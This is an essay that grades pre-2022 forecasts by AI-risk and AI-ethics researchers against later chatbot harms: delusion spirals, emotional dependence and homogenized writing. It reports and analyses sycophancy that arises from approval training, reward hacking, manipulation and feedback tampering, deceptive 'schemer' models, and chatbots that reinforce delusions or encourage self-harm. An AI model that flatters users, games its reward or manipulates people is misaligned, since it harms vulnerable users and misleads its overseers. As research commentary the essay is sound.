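# Near-term harms of language models that skeptics and worriers did not predict

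## What counts as having predicted a harm?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use language models to converse with people. Years before most people had used a language model, some researchers published warnings about them, and others published reasons to think the excitement was overblown. Some of the harm that followed the release of chatbots looked at first unlike anything either group had written about. It is hard to say whether anyone predicted it, because a "prediction" can be anything from a chapter of warnings to half a sentence that happens to fit.

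The dispute is mainly about three harms. A delusion spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief until the user acts on it or suffers from it (newspapers usually call this "AI psychosis"). Emotional dependence is relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that the user finds hard to give up or that displaces other people. Homogenized writing is writing that varies less from person to person because many people use the same or similar models.

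Delusion spirals and emotional dependence harm particular people. Homogenized writing may leave readers worse off even if every writer is content. Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, define harm as wrongly setting back an interest of an individual or a collective, which covers both cases. They also observe, in discussing the harms of business forecasting, that when a harm is spread thinly across society, no single person has much motive to speak up. The same is probably true when writing slowly becomes more alike.

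### How text predictors became chatbots

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that it had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained only to predict the next word from the words before it, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which records a discussion among researchers, calls the two models functionally similar and puts GPT-3's training text at 570 gigabytes. The participants were struck that size alone had given GPT-3 the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples.

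A pure text predictor is awkward to talk to. It may answer a question with four more questions, since web pages often contain lists of them. The remedy was approval training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model so that it gives answers people rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this to GPT-3. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts for GPT-3 to imitate. Next, they marked which of the model's answers they preferred, and a second program, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and training shifted it toward whatever scored well.

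OpenAI named the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and they also preferred the answers of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to those of GPT-3. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the prompt contained all the needed facts. So approval training did real good, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that it used under 2% of the computing and data that the original training took.

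When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, except that the trainers now wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies (OpenAI, 2022). It also acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI's products had more than a billion active users by 31 July 2026. At the start of December 2026, the Chinese news site DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, relaying Bloomberg, put ChatGPT alone at over 1.2 billion weekly users.

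### Why approval can turn into flattery

Unlike a preference for long answers, a preference for agreement among raters can do harm. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest, and approval training can produce it when raters favor answers that share the user's opinion. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train its own models, and found that matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose. Raters also favored true answers, all else equal, but that preference conflicts with the preference for agreement when the user is wrong.

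*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an idealized account in which training multiplies the model's original probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favors answers with high scores.

In an invented example, a user states a false belief that the model, before approval training, agrees with 30% of the time and corrects 70% of the time. If agreement scores one point higher than correction, and $\beta$ is 1, agreement rises to about 54%. If correction scores one point higher, agreement falls to about 14%. So the same procedure can reduce or increase sycophancy. With gentle training, whether agreement rises or falls depends on which kind of answer scores higher on average. With hard training, a few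 flattering answers with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even where corrections score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions, added a mistaken opinion from the user, and produced 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it for each prompt. The endorsements got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the top score. As the number of candidate answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher and fell on the rest.

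Human raters may be less to blame than this suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded three collections of human comparisons for agreeableness. In Anthropic's data, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of about 11 percentage points. The gap was about 9 points in public votes on an open website and 1.5 points in a collection from annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreeable answers appeared in cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

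Personalization also contributed: placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Someone who reasoned in 2021 from raters' preferences alone would have identified only part of the cause.

In one public case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT, in April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version fed users' anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new training signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company thought those clicks had probably favored agreeable replies.

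### Who was forecasting, and until when

"Worriers" here means both AI-risk researchers and AI ethics researchers. AI-risk researchers are mainly concerned that advanced AI may escape human control or cause catastrophe. AI ethics researchers are mainly concerned with harm AI is doing to people now, such as bias, exclusion, misinformation and loss of privacy. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) divides the field similarly, into an "AI-Safety community" and an "AI-Ethics community", and traces their quarrel through social media, conferences and public wagers. Skeptics argued that language models do not understand anything and would prove less capable or useful than their makers claimed.

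These labels are for convenience, and the groups overlap. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Safety researchers collaborated with other safety specialists 73.5% of the time, and ethics researchers collaborated within their own field 68.2% of the time. Yet 51% of authors with at least two papers in the sample had work that matched keywords from both fields. Keyword matching is imprecise, and the study does not treat skeptics as a separate group. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, also found much safety work on practical problems with current systems.

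Some authors belong to more than one group, so it is safer to classify texts than people. Zachary Kenton and Laura Weidinger both co-wrote *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), which belongs with the AI-risk literature, and *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), which belongs with AI ethics. The linguist Emily Bender, first author of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), was both an ethics researcher and a skeptic.

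An early forecast is a statement published before 1 January 2022 about harm that language models might cause. The cutoff helps exclude descriptions of harm already happening, which are easy to mistake for forecasts. Authors could increasingly write such descriptions after 27 January 2022, when OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its paying developers. ChatGPT followed ten months later.

The cutoff is still somewhat arbitrary. InstructGPT models had been in a public trial for more than a year by January 2022, and OpenAI had published work on approval training for text summaries in 2020. A careful reader could therefore have known about the technique by the end of 2021, but could not have known that a billion people would soon be talking to models trained with it.

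### Four grades for a forecast

In a hypothetical case, a window that cancels street noise sells well. Ten years later, a river floods at night, and people who sleep behind these windows drown because the sirens did not wake them. An auditor then collects what experts wrote before the window went on sale and gives each text one of four grades.

| Grade | What the early text does | What the auditor finds |
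|---|---|---|
| Prioritized | Names the harm as a leading concern | A report opens with the warning that sleepers will miss flood sirens |
| Listed | Names the harm among many | A report numbers forty risks; missed sirens are number 31 and get one sentence |
| Mechanism only | Names the cause, but not the harm | An acoustics paper notes that the window removes every loud, steady tone, and treats this as a matter of sound quality |
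| Absent | Names neither | A magazine article warns that the glass will shatter in frost |

Each grade applies to one text and one harm, so the magazine article would get "prioritized" for shattering glass and "absent" for sirens. Grading a text that predicted only a milder version of a harm takes judgment. If a report had said that sleepers might miss the doorbell, "listed" seems fair, provided the auditor notes that the author had in mind an inconvenience rather than a death.

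The GPT-4o affair is a good argument for distinguishing "prioritized" from "listed", because it shows that a risk can be on a list for a long time without changing what anyone does. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally for some time and had research under way on emotional reliance, but no test before the launch measured either. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the trial users liked the new version, and the company launched it.

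### Too generous and too strict

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as having been foreseeable once it has happened. In an audit of old forecasts, it can make a vague sentence look like a prediction. Suppose someone had written that the quiet window "may cut people off from the world around them". After the flood, that reads like a warning about sirens, but earlier it could just as well have meant loneliness, or neighbors who stop greeting each other. An auditor can guard against this by asking whether a reader in the year of publication, who didn't know the outcome, would have taken the sentence to mean this harm.

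An auditor who knows about hindsight bias can overcorrect by demanding too much detail, such as the river, the year and the number of dead in a flood forecast, or a description of ChatGPT in a text from 2021. Everyone fails such a test. Applying it also means judging past authors as if they had today's information and neglected to use it. Worse, it fails to distinguish an author who found the cause but stopped one step short of the harm from one who was thinking about a different danger.

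An audit of forecasters should count false alarms as well as missed harms. If it counted only misses, forecasters would do best by listing every possible harm, and a report with forty risks would beat a report with one, even if thirty-nine of the forty never happened. But a warning can be right even if the harm never occurs. In an example from Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, a drunk driver gets home safely. The driver imposed a risk without causing harm, and a person who warned about the drive was right to do so. Some warnings also prevent the harm they describe. A single false alarm is therefore weak evidence against a forecaster, though a long run of them is stronger evidence if precautions don't explain it.

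The working rule is therefore to quote the early text, date it, say how prominent the passage was, and count false alarms as well as misses.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 is a convenient test case. It lists malicious uses that include misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. These fears rate "prioritized" because OpenAI gave them as its reason for withholding the full model. Whether each came true is a question for the tally of false alarms.

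The post also mentions "AI writing assistants" and "more capable dialogue agents" as ordinary applications, without describing any danger from them. These two kinds of product later exposed people to homogenized writing, emotional dependence and delusion spirals. The grade for all three harms is still "absent", because the post doesn't say how the products could cause them. Its allowance for "other applications we can't yet anticipate" doesn't change the grade, because the phrase refers to malicious applications without identifying any particular one, and a person who grows attached to a chatbot is not misusing it.

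## What did AI-risk researchers expect before 2022?

AI-risk researchers expected a catastrophe that would start with a mistake about goals. Engineers train an AI system to raise a score, which stands in for what they want because that is usually too hard to measure. A weak system will mostly do something useful while raising its score, but a very capable one may find ways to raise it that nobody wanted. If that system also runs companies or armies by then, people may be unable to take back control.

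Before 2022, AI-risk researchers drew their evidence mostly from small systems that failed harmlessly. In one boat-racing game, a program kept scoring points while going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, instead of finishing the race. Researchers retold the story because they thought a far more capable system might fail in the same way where the failure would do real harm. They also tended to treat language models as evidence about later systems rather than as products that might soon hurt a customer.

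### Can a system that only talks do harm?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated what they called reward hacking with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. If its designers reward it for an office free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none. A chatbot that earns approval by flattery does much the same thing.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) says that systems that only give people recommendations, "such as speech systems", have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas a machine that controls an industrial process can do damage that people may be unable to correct. That was a reasonable view in 2016, but it assumes that a person will judge the advice sensibly before any harm occurs, and in a delusion spiral the person's judgment fails. The paper's grade is "absent" for all three harms. Reward hacking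 is too general to count as naming their cause, since it can happen in almost any trained system.

Five years later, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind disputed this view directly. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), they argued that systems limited to producing text could do serious harm by accident, and they listed ways such a system might manipulate someone. It might praise the person, offer superficial sympathy, make them doubt their own judgment so that they rely on its advice, or threaten to stop talking to them.

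They counted a message as manipulative if a person responded in a way that benefited the system, and did so because the message bypassed the person's reasoning, left them in a faulty state of mind or put them under pressure. The benefit could be just a higher training score, and the system did not have to intend to manipulate anyone. Flattery that wins a thumbs-up could therefore qualify.

Kenton and colleagues were particularly worried about what they called feedback tampering, in which training accidentally rewards a system for manipulating people into rating it more highly. Human ratings can discourage manipulation only if the raters recognize it, so the researchers suggested that someone outside the conversation might do the rating. The clicks that contributed to the GPT-4o affair came from users rating their own conversations.

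The paper also mentions vulnerable users. When a group of doctors tested GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients, a patient in the test asked, "Should I kill myself?", and GPT-3 answered, "I think you should." But this example appears under harmful content, apart from the discussion of manipulation, and it concerns a single reply rather than a long conversation that gradually goes wrong. Kenton and colleagues also mentioned the danger of undue trust in a system that people could mistake for a human, but treated it as outside their scope. Flattery, feedback, troubled users and misplaced trust are therefore all in the paper, but the paper does not connect them, so its grade for delusion spirals is "mechanism only". The same grade seems fair for emotional dependence, because a threat to stop talking works only on someone who would mind losing the conversation.

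### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of approval training, described a slow catastrophe in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals one can measure quickly. A campaign can get Bob to vote for Alice by trying many pitches and keeping whatever works, but it can't use the same method to help Bob figure out whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants.

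Christiano thought machine learning would widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. His examples included persuading someone versus helping them find out what is true, and raising someone's reported satisfaction with life versus helping them live well. Both examples closely match the problem with sycophantic chatbots, though he wrote them almost three years before 2022.

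He described larger-scale consequences, in which companies manipulate consumers and capture their regulators, police forces hide their failures, and humanity gradually loses the ability to steer its own future. He also imagined investors whose advisers manipulate them into believing they have affected the world. With hindsight, these investors resemble people in a delusion spiral, but a reader in 2019 would have seen them as an example of people who had lost power. This counts as "mechanism only" for delusion spirals and emotional dependence.

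Ajeya Cotra used the word "sycophant" in a September 2021 essay, *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. Cotra asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no résumés or references and can judge the candidates only by interviews and work trials. Some candidates are saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Others are schemers, who want the company for themselves and behave well until they have it.

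The child stands for the people who train a model, and hiring stands for training. Cotra argues, roughly, that training depends only on outward behavior, and that quite different motives can produce the same good behavior. Training may therefore not produce the motive its designers intended. For example, a network that learns a category from red examples may pick up on their color when its designers meant their shape. She adds that human evaluators make mistakes, such as approving things that only look good, and that a model that pursues approval for its own sake will exploit those mistakes. If the evaluators notice and penalize it, it may become honest or get better at hiding what it does, and these could be hard to tell apart from the outside.

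Cotra expected quite dramatic harm from sycophantic models. In Cotra's examples, a financial adviser model puts its customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look wonderful, a biotechnology model secretly releases pathogens so it can quickly produce the cure, and a journalism model invents outrageous stories, backed by fake video, to attract more readers. Cotra called the misbehavior of existing models "innocuous", meaning it made them less useful and a bit goofy.

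The Ponzi scheme is the closest of these examples to what later happened. The customers like their adviser, rate it highly, and are harmed by what they liked. GPT-4o looks much like this case, with compliments in place of returns. But the customers eventually find that their money is gone, while a person who has come to believe in a cosmic mission may get no such sign that something is wrong. Cotra also had very powerful models in mind, and a model needs far less skill to agree with someone than to design a pathogen. The grade is again "mechanism only" for both delusion spirals and emotional dependence.

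Schemers frightened the field more than sycophants did. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk from 2022, uses Cotra's three candidates and is "concerned primarily with the schemers". That is only one talk, but its focus makes sense for anyone whose main fear is losing control of AI altogether, since a schemer plans to take control and a sycophant only tries to please.

### Bots as company

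Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues came closer to anticipating emotional dependence in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They asked how people should act if many humans "spend most of their time chatting with compelling bots" and little of it with other humans. In the same sentence, they asked how to deal fairly with the economic effects of automation.

This counts as "listed", because displacing other people is part of what emotional dependence means. But Hendrycks and colleagues presented it as a question about values that humanity might have to answer in the future, much as it had faced the question of how to distribute vaccines fairly in recent decades. They proposed research to build systems that can philosophize at an expert level, perhaps starting with one that does well in the philosophy olympiad. Elsewhere they observed that platforms which maximized clicks had unintentionally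 addicted many users and made them worse off, but they did not suggest that a compelling bot might do the same.

This paper may not reflect what its authors feared most. Hendrycks later explained that they wrote it for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the last days of December 2021, went further and considered companion chatbots, which people use as a friend, partner or confidant. Its author had noticed that people already formed something like relationships with weak systems such as Replika. The essay counted a companion bot as successful if a person had an even chance of forming an emotional bond with it within some months. The author gave a 30% chance that such a bot would become feasible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, but called the numbers "very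 made-up".

The same essay warns that even if nobody sets out to build a persuasive system, training on "naive customer feedback" will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their misconceptions. It also compares trust in an AI with the delusions that follow some brain injuries, and raises the possibility that people's sense of whom to trust is similarly easy to tamper with. It recommends, among other things, not training on such feedback at all. OpenAI used feedback of this kind, thumbs-up clicks, in 2025.

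The essay gets a "listed" rating for both delusion spirals and emotional dependence, though it describes only a mild form of the first. The author mainly feared that persuasive AI would help ideologies spread and harden, leading to stable authoritarianism or to groups unable to cooperate. In this scenario, a person's bond with a bot matters because someone could use it to change that person's opinions. The author thought the whole threat was perhaps ten times smaller than that of AI pursuing the wrong goals.

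### Kokotajlo's picture of 2026

In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story of the next five years in AI. It describes life with chatbots in more detail than any of these other texts. Kokotajlo later led the team that wrote the forecast *AI 2027*.

In the scenario, hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots by 2026, and many treat them as friends. The isolated user who thinks the bot is conscious has become a stereotype. One bot drags out conversations because its makers rewarded it for their length, and the scenario describes this problem as easy to fix.

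In Kokotajlo's scenario, people also keep asking the bots whether they have feelings. The bots learn to answer "in whatever way is positively reinforced", with embarrassing results until the companies train them to give approved answers. Kokotajlo guessed that flat denials would not last, because the market would favor bots that said something more interesting about themselves.

Kokotajlo predicted a bot that would stall because it was rewarded for keeping people talking. Such a reward is also an obvious way to make people dependent on the bot, but he treated the result as a product defect rather than a harm to the user. He was right about the fix in a narrow sense, since OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update within three days. Noticing the problem was harder, because trial users had liked the new version.

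Kokotajlo described this difficulty himself when Clara Collier interviewed him about the scenario in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He said a company that wanted to influence its users subtly would do it through a general pattern across all their conversations rather than any particular sentence, much as in the sycophancy affair, where such a pattern makes users more addicted. He also passed on a remark by someone at OpenAI that its product teams were basically training ChatGPT to keep users and sell subscriptions. If this secondhand remark is true, the reward in his 2021 story was less of a beginner's mistake than he had supposed.

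*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, graded 35 of the scenario's claims about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 correct, 9 partly correct and 7 wrong (the printed totals for the last two are each one too low). The share of fully correct claims fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. These counts are rough, because the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. Kokotajlo had offered the scenario as one plausible course of events, which makes 19 correct claims more impressive.

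The grader had the impression that the technical claims were more accurate than those about society. The grader thought one of the worst was the claim that by 2024 chatbots would be fun "for a certain userbase" that companies had already mostly captured, though a reader replied that it seemed completely right. In 2026 Kokotajlo told Collier that he had, if anything, slightly underestimated how widely people would use AI. He also counted his forecast of a flood of AI propaganda as basically a miss. The grading stops before 2026, so it doesn't show how well he described people's friendships with chatbots.

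Collier suggested that the closest real event to Kokotajlo's passage on chatbots' view of themselves was "spiralism", a loose online following in 2025 around the mystical talk of spirals and awakening that some users drew out of chatbots. Kokotajlo agreed that it was a good example. Users had disliked the official answers, looked for stranger ones and posted what they found, and those posts then entered the training data of later models. But he declined full credit because he had not foreseen that the posts would become training data. Kenton and colleagues had warned five months before his scenario that models might learn from text written by other models and grow more confident in it, although they were thinking of bias.

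The scenario includes a mild version of emotional dependence, so its grade for that harm is "listed". For delusion spirals, "mechanism only" seems right. The isolated user holds a belief that is probably false, and the bots say whatever earns a reward, but the story does not connect the two or show the user being harmed.

| Early forecast | Delusion spirals | Emotional dependence | Homogenized writing |
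|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| *What failure looks like*, March 2019 | Mechanism only | Mechanism only | Absent |
| Kenton and colleagues, March 2021 | Mechanism only | Mechanism only | Absent |
| Kokotajlo's scenario, August 2021 | Mechanism only | Listed | Absent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, September 2021 | Mechanism only | Listed | Absent |
| Cotra, September 2021 | Mechanism only | Mechanism only | Absent |
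| *Risks from AI persuasion*, December 2021 | Listed | Listed | Absent |

Hendrycks and colleagues are marked "mechanism only" under delusion spirals because they warned that a system trained for human approval may learn to deceive the people who give that approval. The last column is empty partly because these researchers looked for gaps between what people want and what a system does. When a million people ask for a decent cover letter and each of them gets one, no such gap appears, even if the letters are all alike.

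The catastrophes described in these texts have not happened, but most of the texts give no date and describe far more capable systems. It is too early to judge whether those warnings were false alarms.

### Do delusion spirals confirm the theory?

Some AI-risk researchers have since cited delusion spirals as evidence that they were right. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an August 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They collect press reports, including one about a woman with well-managed schizophrenia who stopped her medication after ChatGPT convinced her that she had been misdiagnosed.

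Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training does not give a system the aims its developers intend, and that a superhuman system would therefore have unintended aims as well. They point to chatbots that will readily explain why one shouldn't tell a person on the edge of psychosis that they are a genius uncovering the secrets of the universe, but do it anyway. The chatbots kept doing this for months while their makers tried to stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to show how training fails, not to argue that small harms now foretell large ones later.

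A man named Allan Brooks escaped from a delusion partly by showing one chatbot's claims to another, which quickly identified them as baseless. Reporters at the *New York Times* then tested the second chatbot and found that it could also reinforce delusions. Because it had been able to identify such claims as baseless, a lack of knowledge does not explain this behavior very well.

Some ChatGPT users would have become psychotic anyway, since about 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point and ChatGPT alone had close to 200 million daily users at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection with an imaginary man, John, who agrees that flattering people near psychosis is harmful but does it regularly. They argue that nobody should give John great power, however fragile his friends were to begin with. This is a sound reply about the chatbot's conduct, but it can't show how many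 people chatbots have made ill, though they also cite users with no history of mental illness.

The inference to unintended aims is the weaker step. In the best-documented case, OpenAI got roughly what it trained for, contrary to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that "you don't get what you train for". It used clicks that favored agreeable answers as a reward, and the model became more agreeable. Shapira and colleagues likewise found reward models that often favored agreement with a user's mistake. This is the failure Christiano described, in which a system follows the wrong measure. A better measure might fix that, but it would not fix a system with strange drives of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares's larger conclusion depends on systems having such drives.

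Later events modestly favor the simpler account. OpenAI reported that targeted training for its next major model, GPT-5, cut the share of sycophantic replies in its tests from 14.5% to under 6%, and that such reductions can sometimes lower user satisfaction. The company seems to have been trading off two things it wanted, less sycophancy and satisfied users.

Yudkowsky and Soares had said they would not be surprised if companies mostly fixed delusion spirals, because a patch could hide the symptom and leave its source in place. That may be true, but it means that persistent spirals would support their theory while a successful fix would not count against it, so neither outcome would give an undecided reader much evidence. There is doubt within the field too. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that if alignment only required training away easily detected faults in a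 model's behavior, it would belong at the trivial end of the difficulty scale. Delusion spirals leave long written transcripts, so once people know to look for them, they seem closer to that kind of fault than to a hidden scheme.

Delusion spirals do support the narrower claim that a system trained to win approval may win it at the expense of the person who gives it. AI-risk researchers published versions of that claim several times before 2022, and they deserve credit for it. They did not predict who the victims would be, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim otherwise. They write that harm to vulnerable people is tragic but is not why they raise the subject. Most of the early texts describe the person who approves of an answer as an unreliable judge of it, and the harm they describe falls on a company, a society or the species. A chatbot developer who read all of them in 2021 would have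 had good reason to distrust users' ratings, but almost no reason to ask whether the most enthusiastic users were still sleeping, taking their medication or speaking to their families.

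## What did AI ethics researchers expect before 2022?

AI ethics researchers expected harm from the everyday use of ordinary models, and they could often point to people already hurt by it. They reasoned, roughly, that a language model learns from text written disproportionately by some kinds of people, and so repeats those people's views, including their prejudices. They also argued that because a few rich companies own the largest models and put them into many products, a single fault can spread widely. In their view, readers trust the output because it is fluent, and the people whom the technology serves worst have the least say in how companies build it.

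A model can do this kind of harm just by copying its training text faithfully, even if it isn't capable enough to game a score.

### Who wrote the training text?

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, discussed environmental harm first. They cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. They also asked who would be harmed by such emissions. Floods had already struck hundreds of thousands of people in Sudan, and the sea may cover the Maldives by 2100, but nobody was building comparable models for Sudanese Arabic or for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives.

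Bender and colleagues next looked at the training text, and concluded that a bigger collection isn't necessarily more varied. GPT-2's text came from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men, and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can skew a collection further. The developers of one large collection threw out every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. Bender and colleagues thought this would also remove much of what LGBTQ people had written for each other.

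The part of the paper most relevant to chatbots explains why people believe generated text. Readers automatically imagine a writer who means something and shares some knowledge with them, even when the text came from a model and nobody meant anything by it. Bender and colleagues called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings together patterns of words according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. They thought it dangerous for such text to enter a conversation with no person accountable for it.

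"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a translation program turned his Arabic Facebook post, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew. It also warns that extremists could use GPT-3 to fill a message board with posts by invented conspiracy theorists, so that a recruit would feel surrounded by like-minded people. The second example is closer to a delusion spiral, because a machine strengthens a false belief until somebody gets hurt. But a delusion spiral can happen without anyone intending it, while this scenario requires a hostile group to set it up, so the grade is "mechanism only".

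The grade for emotional dependence is "absent", although a more generous auditor might disagree. Bender and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that applications that "believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms", which is easy to apply to companion chatbots now. Readers in 2021 had little reason to make that connection, since the harms listed in the same conclusion are stereotyping, denigration, extremism and wrongful arrest.

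Homogenized writing is rated "mechanism only". Bender and colleagues described dominant views passing from training text into generated text, and then into the training text of later models. But they objected to the views themselves, and would presumably have objected just as much if each model had expressed them in an original way.

News coverage simplified the paper further. UW News, the University of Washington's news service, gave racism and environmental damage as its examples of the harms of large models.

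### Propaganda and power

In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. The published summary, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, calls deliberate misuse, such as generating disinformation, "a major discussion point". It also has sections on bias and the effect on jobs.

The participants disagreed about disinformation. One doubted that the danger was large, because photography and Photoshop had raised similar fears and had taught the public to be wary. Paying people to write propaganda might also remain cheaper than generating it. Others thought automation would be far cheaper. Both sides agreed that somebody should study the costs.

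This summary lists approval training as one of nine possible remedies for bias. The only reservation is about who the raters would be and how to choose them. The summary doesn't mention that raters might reward the wrong thing, a concern Kenton and colleagues made central to their paper a month later.

Some participants thought about people in distress, at least in passing, and gave managing a suicide hotline as an example of a task that would be hard to do safely. They also expected changes in how students write essays but didn't say what changes. All three harms are graded "absent". One participant correctly pointed out that nobody could anticipate everything GPT-3 might do, because it accepts any input, but this gets no more credit than OpenAI's similar remark about GPT-2.

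The largest survey of the period was *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford. It covers models, including language models, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The researchers published it in August 2021 and revised it in 2022. Its part on society has six chapters, on inequity, misuse, the environment, law, economics and what the researchers called the ethics of scale. They did not rank the risks.

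The misuse chapter is mainly about propaganda and harassment. A Russian influence operation aimed at Americans had a budget of $12.2 million in 2017, and Russians later paid American freelancers $75 to $200 per article. Bommasani and colleagues expected that a model and a few editors could do such work for less. They thought personalized text was dangerous because of the malicious people who would use it, and feared that harassers and extortionists would have a model tailor messages to individual victims.

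In the chapter on scale, the danger is that many institutions will rely on the same few models. If employers and lenders all adapt one model, they may all reject the same person for the same arbitrary reason, which is mostly what the authors meant by "homogenization". They also worried that only governments and very rich companies would be able to afford the largest models, and that these companies would collect more and more personal data to train them. They asked developers to consider when not to build a model.

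The chapter ends with an admission that many implications of the models' "generative and interactive capacities remain unsurveyed". This was a large gap, because chatbots work by generating text and interacting with people. Another chapter in the survey, on interaction, raises the question of whether having a model write our emails will "alter our writing styles", but it doesn't suggest that those styles might become more alike. Since these chapters identify the cause of homogenized writing, the use of one model for many purposes, they get a rating of "mechanism only" for that harm and "absent" for delusion spirals and emotional dependence.

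### Twenty-one risks

The most complete early list came from DeepMind in December 2021. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues described 21 risks in six areas. They marked a risk "observed" if it was already well documented, and "anticipated" if researchers still had to establish how likely it was.

| Area | Observed | Anticipated | An example from the list |
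|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | 0 | GPT-3 associates Muslims with terrorism |
| Information hazards | 1 | 2 | A chatbot discloses people's addresses and bank account numbers |
| Misinformation | 3 | 0 | A chatbot mistakes the signs of an aneurysm for a hangover |
| Malicious uses | 0 | 4 | A swindler automates the conversation with a victim |
| Human-computer interaction | 1 | 2 | Users overestimate a chatbot because it seems human |
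| Automation, access and environment | 2 | 2 | Generated stories compete with the authors they imitate |

Eleven of the 21 risks were thus already happening in some form. Recording them was useful, but it is easier than forecasting.

Weidinger and colleagues open their discussion of human-computer interaction with an invented user who feels anxious and sad and wants therapy, "Or a friend!" The chatbot replies that it is a fully qualified therapist. They explained that people are used to conversing only with other people, so they may credit a fluent machine with empathy, sound reasoning and a stable identity, even if they know it isn't human. In research from 2012, people responded more socially to more human-like chatbots even though they knew they were talking to a machine.

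The researchers expected such users to trust chatbots too much, for example by relying on one for psychotherapy or acting on its answers without thinking. The one psychological harm they named at this point was disappointment, when a chatbot turns out to be unsuited to what the user wants. Emotional dependence is nearly the opposite, because the user keeps coming back when the chatbot doesn't disappoint them.

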